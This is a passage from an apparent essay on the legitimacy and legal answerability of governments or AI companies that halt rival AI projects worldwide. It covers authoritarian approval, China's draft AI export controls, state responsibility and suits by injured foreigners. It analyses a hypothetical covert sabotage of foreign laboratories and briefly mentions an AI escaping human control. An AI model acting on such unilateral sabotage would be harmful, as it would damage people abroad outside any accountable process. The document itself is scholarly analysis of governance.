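The company's limit on autonomous weapons would have done more for foreigners, because people abroad would be the most likely targets. But Amodei defended it mainly by citing unreliable technology and the risk to "America's warfighters and civilians". Anthropic's charter names humanity, yet on surveillance the company drew almost the same line between citizens and foreigners as the government did, possibly because American voters, customers and courts could put pressure on it over the surveillance of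 Americans. Privacy International thinks AI companies feel this pressure because they are American, and argues that they should also answer for everyone else's privacy.

Irion doubts that foreign governments should seek this protection from AI companies, whose contracts would probably repeat the American distinction. She wants the European Union to demand that its citizens' data get the same safeguards as Americans' data, and she wants countries to agree on binding rules for AI surveillance. A treaty could at least bind the government no matter which company supplied its AI, whereas Anthropic's refusal did not stop the department from turning to Anthropic's competitors.

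## What approval by an authoritarian government adds

A treaty on AI surveillance, of the kind Irion wants, would need signatures from unelected governments. Few diplomats doubt that China's government can sign for China, but it is less clear whether its signature has any moral weight. The same doubt arises in the test case, where a company that planned to halt the world's AI projects might seek an authoritarian government's approval, or such a government might impose the halt itself.

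An elected government seems to have a better claim than an authoritarian one, but the "equally unelected" argument makes it hard to say why the election should matter to a foreigner. The shopkeeper in Nairobi had no say in choosing either the American or the Chinese government. If a government could have standing to decide for her only if she had such a say, neither would have it, and it might seem to make no difference to her which of them imposed or approved a halt.

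That conclusion does not follow. Neither of two strangers has a right to manage a traveller's savings, but if one of them will do it anyway, she has reason to prefer the one whose family would notice and stop him. Governments might also get standing from something other than elections, and some of those other sources would also support an authoritarian government's claim to it.

### Power to bind a country

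Under international law, it mostly doesn't matter how a government came to power. A government that effectively controls a state can usually sign treaties and contracts that bind the state even after that government falls.

The classic case concerns Federico Tinoco, who seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and lost it in 1919. The next government cancelled a debt to the Royal Bank of Canada and an oil concession that Tinoco had granted to a British company. Britain had never recognised Tinoco's government, but it took up both companies' claims. William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, arbitrated the dispute in 1923. He held that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica because it had actually controlled the country. The companies still lost most of what they wanted, because the concession broke Tinoco's own constitution and the bank had known that its money was for the personal use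 of Tinoco and his brother.

States sometimes depart from this rule. After soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991, the United Nations went on treating him as the country's leader. In 1994 the Security Council authorised force to restore him.

The rule has a practical justification, since other countries could not hold an undemocratic state to its promises if nobody could make promises for it. In the test case, the Chinese government could commit China to a halt and enforce it there, whereas a company can commit only itself. But a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, so neither the Chinese nor the US government could commit Kenya to a halt.

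### Decent governments and effective ones

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls offers a moral reason to respect some undemocratic governments. He argues that liberal countries should treat "decent" societies as equals and not press them to become liberal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, a decent society has no aggressive foreign policy and secures a core list of human rights, which does not include a right to vote. Its government consults representatives of every social group and gives protesters a conscientious answer. Rawls's imaginary example is Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office but other believers practise their religions without fear.

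Critics think this concedes too much. In *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, Tasioulas (2002) rejects Rawls's view that Kazanistan is the best we can realistically hope for. *Beyond democracy promotion* defends Rawls, arguing that Western countries would do better to recognise decency than to promote democracy, and that this might even produce more democracies in the long term.

If Rawls is right, Kazanistan's approval of a halt counts as its people's approval, which is more than any company could offer. But many authoritarian governments would not qualify. China's, for example, would have trouble meeting the standard because it imprisons people for organising protests. Good results would not make up for this, because Rawls does not count "benevolent absolutisms" as well-ordered. These governments honour most human rights but give their people no meaningful part in political decisions.

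Decency also doesn't give a government authority abroad. Rawls's peoples are free and independent, and they may not intervene in one another's affairs except over grave violations of human rights. They may defend themselves, so Kazanistan could claim self-defence if it halted a laboratory in Seoul, but an elected government could make the same claim.

Daniel Bell gives more credit for results. In *The China Model* (2015) he defends political meritocracy, in which officials rise through examinations and their record in lower posts. One of his objections to elections is that elected leaders have to serve voters, so people who are affected but cannot vote, such as foreigners and future generations, tend to lose out. Leaders who do not face elections could in principle give these people more weight.

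This is a fair criticism of elections, but not having to face voters does not give an official a reason to care about foreigners. A Chinese official's career depends on superiors, who care mostly about growth and order in China. The most impressive result that defenders of the Chinese system cite is that nearly 800 million people escaped extreme poverty over four decades, but those people live in China. Companies could also base a claim on results. An AI company that had done more than any government to cure diseases in Kenya would have the better claim over the shopkeeper on this ground.

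Someone does not have authority just because obeying him leads to good results. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because a committed Nazi would run it better. He has to follow orders to keep the job, and by following them he slows production, which is what he ought to do. It would be absurd to conclude that the Nazis have authority over him.

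### Rulers who sell what they do not own

Thomas Pogge attacks the rule of effective control in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). He points out that anyone who seizes power in a country can sell its oil, and the buyer becomes the lawful owner. If robbers overpower the guards of a warehouse and sell the goods, the buyer does not legally own them. The new ruler can also borrow in the country's name and leave later generations to repay the loan. Pogge thinks these two privileges harm poor countries by making coups profitable and helping oppressive rulers pay for their armies.

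Leif Wenar argues in *Property Rights and the Resource Curse* (2008) that a country's resources, including oil, belong to its people, so a ruler may sell them only with the people's authorisation. Silence can count as authorisation, but only if people can find out about the sale and can object to it without risking prison or worse. Wenar proposed treating the countries with the worst ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties, as places where nobody could have authorised the sale.

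A government that agrees to stop all advanced AI work for ten years also gives up something on its people's behalf. The comparison with oil is loose, because laboratories usually have owners while oil fields, on Wenar's view, belong to a country's people, but his test still seems apt. If Chinese citizens could not learn the terms of the deal or campaign against it, their government's signature would be poor evidence that they accepted it.

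Even if an authoritarian government has no standing to approve an action on its people's behalf, outsiders do not gain a right to act without its approval. A dictator may have no right to sell his country's oil, but an oil company has no right to take it for nothing either. Likewise, even if Beijing cannot speak for Chinese developers, that does not give an American company or government the right to shut their laboratories.

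Christiano's *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015) applies a similar test to treaties. He thinks the consent of states matters because states are still by far the most important means of making large-scale power answerable to ordinary people. A state's consent therefore gives a treaty democratic legitimacy only if the state is highly representative of its population. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) describes a related standard, under which global institutions must keep the consent of democratic states, not violate basic human rights, and let outsiders monitor what they do.

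Christiano also limits a state's right to refuse. States must cooperate on some aims, such as peace and avoiding environmental disaster. A state may stay out of a particular scheme if it has reasons that reasonable people could accept and proposes a feasible alternative, but not because it wants others to carry the burden or rejects what 97% of well-informed scientists believe about the climate. If it refuses for either of those reasons, other states may press it to join, and sometimes coerce it. Experts disagree far more about the danger from AI than about the causes of climate change, so a government that refused a worldwide halt in good faith would probably keep its immunity. Christiano also has the community of states judge whether a refusal is reasonable, so one government could not declare its rivals unreasonable and proceed.

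On this view, the Kenyan government's approval matters more to the shopkeeper than the American or Chinese government's, because Kenya holds contested elections and its government is the only one she can help vote out.

### A billion subjects or five million citizens

China has about 1.4 billion people, or 17% of the world's population. New Zealand has about five million, or 0.06%. If standing depended on how many people a government represents, the Chinese government would have as much standing as New Zealand's even if it represented only one in 280 of its people.

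But this calculation assumes that representing more people gives a government more standing to act for anyone, including the shopkeeper, whom neither government represents. New Zealand's approval gives her some evidence that people who could have objected did not, although their interests may be quite unlike hers. She can learn from China's approval what its leaders want, but perhaps little about what its 1.4 billion people want.

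China's approval would matter much more in practice. Some of the world's leading AI developers are Chinese, so a halt that China accepted would be far easier to maintain and less likely to start a war. That is a good reason to seek its agreement, and perhaps to admit it to a joint project, but the reason is based on power, and a company with enough laboratories could offer something similar.

Ignoring the Chinese government because it is undemocratic would leave China's 1.4 billion people without the only institution that can currently negotiate for them, however badly it does so. An American decision would not represent them any better.

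### Whether democracies treat foreigners better

An elected government can make better decisions for foreigners even if it has no authority over them. Voters can remove it, courts can overrule it, and newspapers and opposition parties can embarrass it. Foreigners don't control these checks, but citizens sometimes use them on foreigners' behalf. Christiano cites the American protests against the Vietnam War, which were partly about what the war was doing to the Vietnamese. In his view, elected officials represent citizens' concern for other people as well as citizens' own interests.

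These checks matter more the longer a halt lasts. An elected government that kept foreign laboratories shut for its own profit would at least face an election, and its successor could reconsider the halt. Nobody could be confident of removing an authoritarian government that had the world's only advanced AI.

According to Christiano, Álvarez (2016) argues that democracies are inherently biased towards their own citizens' welfare, which makes it nearly impossible for them to meet their obligations to the rest of the world. Christiano admits that this bias explains why rich democracies have failed badly on aid, climate change and trade. But he denies that it is inherent, because citizens can come to care about strangers abroad as they do about strangers at home, and because countries differ so much. Aid figures support both of them. In 2024 the members of the OECD's main group of donor countries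 gave 0.33% of their national income in aid, less than half of the 0.7% target. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met it. But the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, gave 1.17% in 2014, more than any of those four gave in 2024. Much of that money went to Egypt, whose military-backed government the Emirates wanted to support.

The best-known evidence in favour of democracies is that established ones have hardly ever fought one another. This protects foreigners who live in democracies more than those who don't. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, reports surveys that asked people whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Describing that country as a democracy reduced support for a strike by about 13 percentage points in Britain and 11 in the United States. A developer in Seoul might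 therefore expect more restraint from American voters than a developer in Shanghai could, although neither can vote in America.

Other findings are worse for democracies:

- Alexander Downes, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), found that democracies were no less likely than other states to target enemy civilians in war, and somewhat more likely to do so when a war became long and costly.
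- Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), found that nearly 60% of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.
- Rawls himself noted that the United States had helped to overthrow elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran. It did so covertly, so voters had no chance to object.

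These findings do not show that authoritarian governments would do better, and survey answers from people living under such governments are hard to interpret. Their treatment of migrants allows a more direct comparison. The Gulf monarchies admit many more foreign workers for their size than Western democracies do, but give them far fewer rights. Martin Ruhs found a similar trade-off when he examined 104 labour immigration programmes in 46 countries for *The Price of Rights* (2013).

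Being elected seems to make a government safer for foreigners mainly when its citizens know what it is doing and do not think their own lives depend on it. A secret operation to sabotage rival AI projects in response to a supposed threat to everyone would meet neither condition.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports and require licences for others. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the banned items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for national defence. Models with at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or with certain world-leading abilities, could need a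 licence. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are both above that size.

The commerce ministry said its aims were strengthening security, preventing misuse and "ensuring that AI remains under human control". According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it was worried about systems that could write and modify malicious software by themselves. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) adds that the ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who also wanted to keep core technologies in the country. This is an ordinary national interest that foreigners have no obvious reason to share.

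The draft has wide exemptions. It does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology that developers have already made public, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. An analyst in Lyon who uses a Chinese model online would notice no change, but a French hospital that wants to run a new Chinese model on its own servers, to keep patients' records in the building, might have to wait for a Chinese official to approve it.

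This process treated foreigners better in some respects than the American order of June 2026 had. China's unelected government gave more warning and proposed to restrict less. It published a draft and took comments until 15 November, although exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once. The American order took effect on the day Anthropic received it, and it covered even foreigners who only used the models online.

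Commercial interest may explain China's restraint, since its companies have been winning foreign customers with cheap models. The restraint may not last. AsiaOne mentions a July Reuters report that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

One advantage of an elected government is that those affected by its decisions can challenge them openly, as happened after the American order took effect. Anthropic publicly called for a fair and transparent process set out in law. Mayer Brown reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. It is unclear how much the lawsuit or the criticism contributed to the order's withdrawal. Chinese companies have reason to be more careful about challenging their government. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba,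 criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020, and less than two weeks later the authorities stopped the stock market listing of his company Ant Group.

### Companies with a government's permission

A company might claim that a government's approval gives it standing it would otherwise lack. China and the United States now both provide examples of such approval. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account linked to state television. OpenAI agreed to let the US government screen the users of its new model, GPT-5.6, according to Ruwitch and Simon's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026).

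A licence removes the licensing government's objection and may give the company some authority at home. It cannot give the company authority over foreigners, because the government has none to pass on. This is equally true of licences from Washington and Beijing.

A foreigner can still learn something about the company from the licence. If officials tested a model for dangerous abilities, and journalists and courts could examine how they tested it, the officials' approval would be useful evidence that the model was safe. A democracy's approval is therefore better evidence, but only when the government works openly, and OpenAI shared the list of its first approved users with the government but not the public. Both governments were also looking mainly for dangers to their own countries.

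A company in a democracy is freer to refuse what its government wants and to challenge any retaliation in court, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Department of War. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a company there would find it much harder to refuse an order to sabotage foreign laboratories. If an American company carried out such an order, at least the government and the company would have had a real chance to stop it, whereas with a Chinese company perhaps only the government would have.

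Foreigners can also reduce their dependence on both governments by downloading an open model, which they can keep running on their own computers whatever either government later decides about licences.

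## Answerability under international law for states and companies

A country is responsible for what its government does to other countries, even after that government has fallen. No comparable general rule covers companies. If American intelligence officers wiped a laboratory's computers in Seoul, South Korea would probably have a claim against the United States under international law, but it would have no such claim against an American company that did the same on its own initiative. This may be a reason for people abroad to prefer that a government, rather than a company, carry out a halt.

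### Who has rights and duties under international law

International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law, and usually to enforce those rights by bringing claims. States have it in full, so they can make treaties, owe duties to one another and bring claims against one another. Some other bodies have it in part. After extremists murdered a United Nations mediator in Jerusalem in 1948, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that the UN could itself claim compensation from a state.

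International law gives companies mostly rights rather than duties. Many investment treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim directly against the government of the country it has invested in, for instance if that government seizes a factory without paying for it. Philip Morris used one of these treaties in 2011 to challenge Australia's plain packaging law for cigarettes. The company lost, but the treaty had let it bring a claim against a government without giving it any duties towards Australian smokers.

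Human rights law has a similar imbalance. It has traditionally treated states, with few exceptions, as the only actors that can violate human rights, as Mende explains in *The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011)*. The UN Human Rights Council tried to fill part of this gap in June 2011, when it unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles, drafted by the political scientist John Ruggie. Under these principles, every company, whatever its size or location, should obey the applicable laws and respect human rights. In practice, a company should check beforehand whether its activities could harm people's rights, try to prevent the harm, and help to put right any that it causes. Before halting anything, an AI company that followed the principles would have to consider whether doing so could harm people abroad, such as the shopkeeper in Nairobi.

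Ruggie called the principles the "authoritative global reference point" for business and human rights, according to *New Guiding Principles on Business and human rights* (2011), a press release from the UN human rights office. But they are not a treaty, and by their own terms they create no new obligations under international law. A company that ignores them may lose customers or investors, or break a national law with similar duties, but it does not commit an international wrong.

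### When a state has committed a wrong

The rules for states are much more developed than those for companies. The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, set them out in its articles on *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). States have not turned these articles into a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treats many of them as customary law, which binds states because they consistently follow it and regard it as binding.

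Under Article 2, a state commits a wrong when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations. Three articles settle most questions about whose conduct counts:

- Article 4 covers the state's organs, which include ministries, courts, legislatures, armies and local police forces.
- Article 5 covers people and companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they are using that authority. If a railway company has police powers, the state answers for its arrests but not for its ticket sales.
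- Article 8 covers anyone who acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

A state is responsible for what its officials do when they use their official position, even if they exceed their orders. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) cites the case of two Mexican officers who failed to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, then took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was held responsible because the men had used their position as officers.

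A breach is any failure to do what an obligation requires. States' obligations come from treaties and custom, not from the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. A state cannot excuse a breach on the ground that its own law allowed it. A domestic law authorising spies to sabotage a foreign laboratory therefore does not change the state's obligations to other countries.

A state that breaches international law must stop, and Article 31 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility requires it to make full reparation for the injury. This may mean restoring what it damaged, paying for what it cannot restore, and apologising. Normally the injured state complains, but under Article 48 any state may complain about the breach of a duty owed to the international community as a whole, such as the duty not to commit aggression or genocide. That state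 can demand that the wrongdoer stop and compensate the victims, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

States also have to control some of what private companies do on their territory. In the classic case, fumes from a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged land in Washington State. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, an arbitral tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for the damage since 1932. In 1941 it held that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada was held responsible even though a private company owned the smelter.

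In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of more than forty British sailors, killed by mines in Albanian waters. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. It relied on the broader rule that every state has a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

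The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), issued in July, applies the duty of prevention to climate change. The court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another. It held that states must act with due diligence, using all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the environment, but need not guarantee success. States must do more when the harm is more likely or more serious, and scientific uncertainty does not justify delay. They may also have to assess risks beforehand, notify and consult other states, and regulate private companies. Because the duty to protect the climate is owed to all states, any state may complain of a breach.

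An advisory opinion is not binding, and this one is about the environment. An AI that escaped human control might kill everyone without polluting anything, so lawyers would have to extend the duty by analogy or rely on the broader rule from the Albanian case. The extension seems reasonable, since a state that must control fumes should not be free to ignore a laboratory that endangers the whole world.

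If this view is right, it applies first to the countries where the dangerous projects are. South Korea would have to supervise the laboratory in Seoul, and the United States its own AI companies. If they failed to do so, Kenya could complain before any disaster happened. An injured state could also take countermeasures, such as suspending trade concessions it owes to the state at fault, but countermeasures may not involve force. A government that fears a foreign project could therefore try several things under these rules before sabotage, although few would work within a week.

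### If a state carries out the halt

When intelligence officers wipe the computers in Seoul, their conduct counts as that of the United States under Article 4, although South Korea might struggle to prove who did it. South Korea would say that the operation violated its sovereignty and the ban on intervening in its affairs. Governments disagree about when a cyber operation violates either, but destroying a major laboratory's systems would be a strong case.

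The United States might reply that it acted in self-defence, but that would be hard to maintain against people who were doing research, however dangerous, and had not attacked anyone. A plea of necessity under Article 25 fits better, but its conditions are strict. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community as a whole. The state making the plea must also not have contributed to the situation, which the United States might struggle to show because its own companies had been racing the laboratory in Seoul.

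Even a successful plea would excuse the United States only while the danger lasted, and the United States might still have to compensate the laboratory. Without a valid excuse, the United States would have to stop interfering, restore the data if it could, and pay for any remaining damage, including lost profits that South Korea could prove.

The shopkeeper in Nairobi would get much less. She could not bring a claim under these rules herself, so Kenya would have to bring it for her, as Britain did for the two companies in the Tinoco case. Kenya would need to identify an obligation that the United States had breached. That would be easy if the halt closed a laboratory in Kenya, but if it only delayed cheaper medicines, there may be no such obligation, because states generally have no duty to let foreigners benefit from research in a third country. If the United States had bombed the laboratory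 in South Korea, Kenya could complain of aggression under Article 48, but any compensation would go to South Korea.

### If a company carries out the halt

If a company wipes the same computers on its own initiative, the claim against it fails because the 2001 articles apply only to states and the company has broken no international obligation of its own. South Korea would have to show that the company's home state was responsible. National courts might still hold the company liable, depending on their own laws.

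The simplest case is one in which the American government told the company to do it. A defence contract or a subsidy would not be enough. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held the United States responsible for arming and financing the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for all their abuses, because there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. State ownership alone is not enough either. The International Law Commission cites a case in which a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property. The tribunal did not hold Iran responsible because nothing showed that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. South Korea would face the same problem with a partly state-owned Chinese AI company.

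A government can also become responsible for a private act afterwards by adopting it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. The ICJ treated the occupation itself as an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it. The United States might become responsible in the same way if a company's halt surprised the president, but the president then announced that the country would keep the foreign laboratories closed.

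Otherwise South Korea would have to argue that the United States had failed to prevent the sabotage. That claim would be weak if a few employees had planned it in secret, though the United States would still have to investigate once it found out. The claim would be much stronger if U.S. officials had watched for years as the company acquired the ability to disable foreign laboratories and had made no rules about using it. The United States would then answer for its own negligence, not for the sabotage, and South Korea would have to prove that proper supervision would have made a difference.

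South Korea sometimes has someone to complain to even when a company orders the halt. But South Korea has to prove more than it would if the American government had acted itself, and Americans would hold much of the evidence.

### Whether answerability favours governments

The argument for preferring a government is that the state has to answer for what its government does. A state cannot avoid its debts by dissolving itself or by blaming one of its agencies, and it can raise taxes to pay. A company can go bankrupt, and its shareholders usually lose no more than they invested.

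International law can hold even a powerful state answerable, as it did France for sinking the *Rainbow Warrior*. France first denied involvement. It and New Zealand later asked the UN Secretary-General for a ruling, and in 1986 France apologised and paid New Zealand $7 million. New Zealand handed over two French agents on condition that they spend three years on a Pacific island. When France took them home early, an arbitral tribunal found that it had broken its obligations again.

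But France had agreed to both proceedings, and an international court usually cannot hear a case against a state that has not consented. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) likewise records that the arbitration rested on a special agreement between Canada and the United States. Britain is the only one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members that accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in general, and it makes exceptions. South Korea could take the United States to the ICJ only if a treaty between them allowed it or the United States agreed.

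Powerful states can also ignore a judgment. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ rejected the American claim of self-defence and held that the United States owed reparation for supporting the contras and mining Nicaragua's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings. It vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply and never paid. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after a government friendlier to the United States took power. A state with the only advanced AI project in the world would have even less reason to worry about a court or another country's countermeasures.

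Even if answerability is a reason to prefer governments to firms, it does not favor elected governments over unelected ones. The International Law Commission considered it undesirable to excuse a new government from responsibility because of how it came to power. China and the United States would therefore owe South Korea the same reparation for the same sabotage. This is sensible, since illegitimacy should not shield a dictator from liability. An elected government might face more pressure at home to pay, although the United States, a democracy, refused to pay Nicaragua.

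Having to answer for an act also does not give anyone a right to do it. A well-insured driver is more likely to be able to compensate the people he hits, but he has no more right to hit them than an uninsured driver. State responsibility arises only when a state has done something it had no right to do, so it cannot give a state standing to halt foreign projects. If the halt were lawful, the general rules on state responsibility would not require the state to make any reparation, however much the shopkeeper had lost.

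A company could also make itself more answerable than the law requires by signing contracts with foreign governments that bind it to accept arbitration, and by depositing money in advance to pay any award. Kenya might reasonably prefer such a company to a state that recognised no court's authority over it.

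## Where an injured foreigner can sue governments and companies

Kenya might never take up the shopkeeper's claim against another state, so it matters whether she can sue for herself. Suppose the actor carries out the halt by sending malicious software to wipe its rivals' computers, and the software spreads to a hospital in Nairobi, much as Russia's NotPetya attack on Ukraine spread to companies around the world in 2017. A machine fails during her operation and leaves her disabled. It would be hard to prove who sent the software, and even if she could, her chances would depend heavily on whether the sender was a government or a company.

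### A foreign government in her own courts

She would naturally sue first in Nairobi. A government would plead sovereign immunity, the rule that courts usually cannot hear a case against a state without its consent. Most countries now make an exception for commercial dealings, so she could probably sue an embassy over an unpaid grocery bill. The exception does not cover an intelligence operation, which is not commercial. In 1983 Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed a claim against the British Ministry of Defence over a road accident involving a British soldier, because it regarded training troops as a sovereign activity.

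Many countries also make an exception to foreign governments' immunity for injuries on their own soil. The United States does this in its Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. That year Chile's secret police used a car bomb in Washington to kill Orlando Letelier, an exiled former minister, and an American colleague. Their families sued Chile under the Act, and in 1980 a judge awarded them about $5 million. An appeals court later stopped them from collecting it from Chile's state airline. Chile paid about $2.6 million in 1992, after returning to democracy and agreeing with the United States to let a commission set the amount.

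This exception may not cover software. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by an American who said Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer in Maryland. The judges held that the whole wrong must occur in the United States, and Ethiopia had sent the program from abroad. If Kenyan judges reasoned the same way, the shopkeeper could sue over a bomb that an agent planted in Nairobi but not over code sent from Virginia.

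A state keeps its immunity even for very serious wrongs. In 1944, German soldiers deported Luigi Ferrini from Italy to do forced labour in an armaments factory. Italy's highest court let him sue Germany in 2004, and Germany brought a case against Italy at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (Germany v. Italy, 2012), the ICJ held by twelve votes to three that Italy had broken international law by hearing such cases. It reasoned that immunity determines which court may hear a case, not whether the defendant did wrong, and that it applies even if the victims have no other way to get compensation. The judges suggested that the two governments negotiate. Italy's Constitutional Court refused to apply the ruling in 2014, and in 2022 Italy set up a taxpayer-funded scheme to compensate the victims itself.

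Some other national judges also reject this rule. In January 2021 a Seoul court ordered Japan to pay 100 million won (about $90,000) for each of twelve women whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery, and the Seoul High Court ruled similarly in 2023. Japan considers these rulings illegal and has not paid. The developer in Seoul could cite them if a foreign government wiped her computers, but she might have the same trouble collecting, because courts generally cannot seize an embassy or a warship to pay a judgment.

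### The government's own courts

A state can allow people to sue it in its own courts. The United States does so in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which covers many injuries that federal employees wrongfully cause but excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". The Supreme Court read this exclusion broadly in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). American drug agents had hired Mexicans to kidnap Humberto Álvarez-Machain, a doctor, in Guadalajara. He argued that officials had planned the kidnapping in the United States, but the court held that the exclusion applies to any injury suffered abroad. The shopkeeper would lose for the same reason.

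An injured foreigner could try suing American officials personally, but *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020) makes success unlikely. In 2010 Jesus Mesa, a Border Patrol agent on American soil, shot and killed Sergio Hernández, a fifteen-year-old on the Mexican side of the border. Mexico asked for Mesa's extradition and the United States refused. The boy's parents sued Mesa for violating the Constitution. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they could not claim damages, because a cross-border shooting raises questions of diplomacy and national security that judges should leave to Congress and the president. A secret operation against foreign AI laboratories would raise many more such questions.

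British courts have been more open to such claims. A few elderly Kenyans sued in London over torture under colonial rule in the 1950s, and a judge twice refused to throw their case out. In 2013 Britain agreed to pay £19.9 million, including legal costs, to settle the claims of 5,228 Kenyan torture victims. But the money came about sixty years after the torture, and a later suit on behalf of some 40,000 others failed. Even a settlement like this seems unlikely against an authoritarian government. China's State Compensation Law lets foreigners claim for some unlawful acts by officials if their own countries give Chinese citizens the same right, but few people would expect a Chinese court to order payment for a secret operation abroad.

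### A company in Nairobi or the United States

A company has no immunity in Kenya. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court rejected Meta's objection that Kenyan courts had no power over the company, and decided that it could hear a claim over Facebook posts that allegedly led to killings in Ethiopia. If the shopkeeper won a similar case against an AI company, she might still have to go to the United States to collect the money.

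For decades, foreigners with human rights claims against companies relied on the Alien Tort Statute, an American law of 1789 that lets federal courts hear foreigners' suits over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". The Supreme Court has steadily narrowed it. In *Kiobel* (2013), Nigerians accused Shell of helping their government attack protesters, and the court ruled out claims over wrongs committed outside the United States. In *Jesner* (2018), a case against a Jordanian bank accused of moving money for terrorists, the court barred claims against foreign companies. In *Nestlé* (2021), six Malians said that traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms that supplied two companies with American operations. The court held that general business decisions made in the United States did not connect the case closely enough to the country.

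The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) ruled out almost all claims under the statute. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China persecutes, alleged that the American company Cisco had built surveillance technology that Chinese officials used to find and torture them. The majority held that judges may create no new claims under the statute, which leaves only claims over three wrongs that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. In a footnote, the majority noted that few plaintiffs had won a final judgment under the statute but many more had obtained large settlements. So the ruling may mainly take away victims' power to bargain for settlements.

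The shopkeeper would lose less than the Falun Gong members did, because she could bring an ordinary claim for negligence or hacking under state law. Indonesian villagers sued Exxon Mobil, accusing soldiers who guarded one of its gas fields of murder and torture. Their claims under the Alien Tort Statute failed, but their ordinary tort claims continued, and Exxon settled in 2023, 22 years after they had sued. An AI company might persuade an American judge that the shopkeeper's case should be heard in Kenya. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a California law in force since January bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

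### European courts

The shopkeeper could also sue in England if the company responsible is based there, as Google DeepMind is. Two cases have made it easier to sue English parent companies over what their foreign subsidiaries do. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers said that a copper mine had polluted their water. Britain's Supreme Court let them sue Vedanta, the mine's parent company, because Vedanta had arguably taken on responsibility for how the mine operated and because the villagers were unlikely to find well-funded lawyers in Zambia. In *Okpabi v. Shell* (2021), the court let Nigerian communities sue Shell's parent company over oil spills. Both rulings only allowed the claims to go ahead. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability. The Nigerians were still waiting for a full trial ten years after they first sued.

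A German case suggests that someone might be able to sue before any harm occurs. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Peru, feared that a glacial lake would flood his house as the climate warmed. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of protecting the area, or about €17,000, because researchers had attributed 0.47% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions to the company. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Hamm rejected his claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at about 1%. But the judges accepted that a large emitter can in principle owe people abroad a share of the cost of protection. If courts applied this reasoning to AI, each developer in a race might have to pay for its share of the danger.

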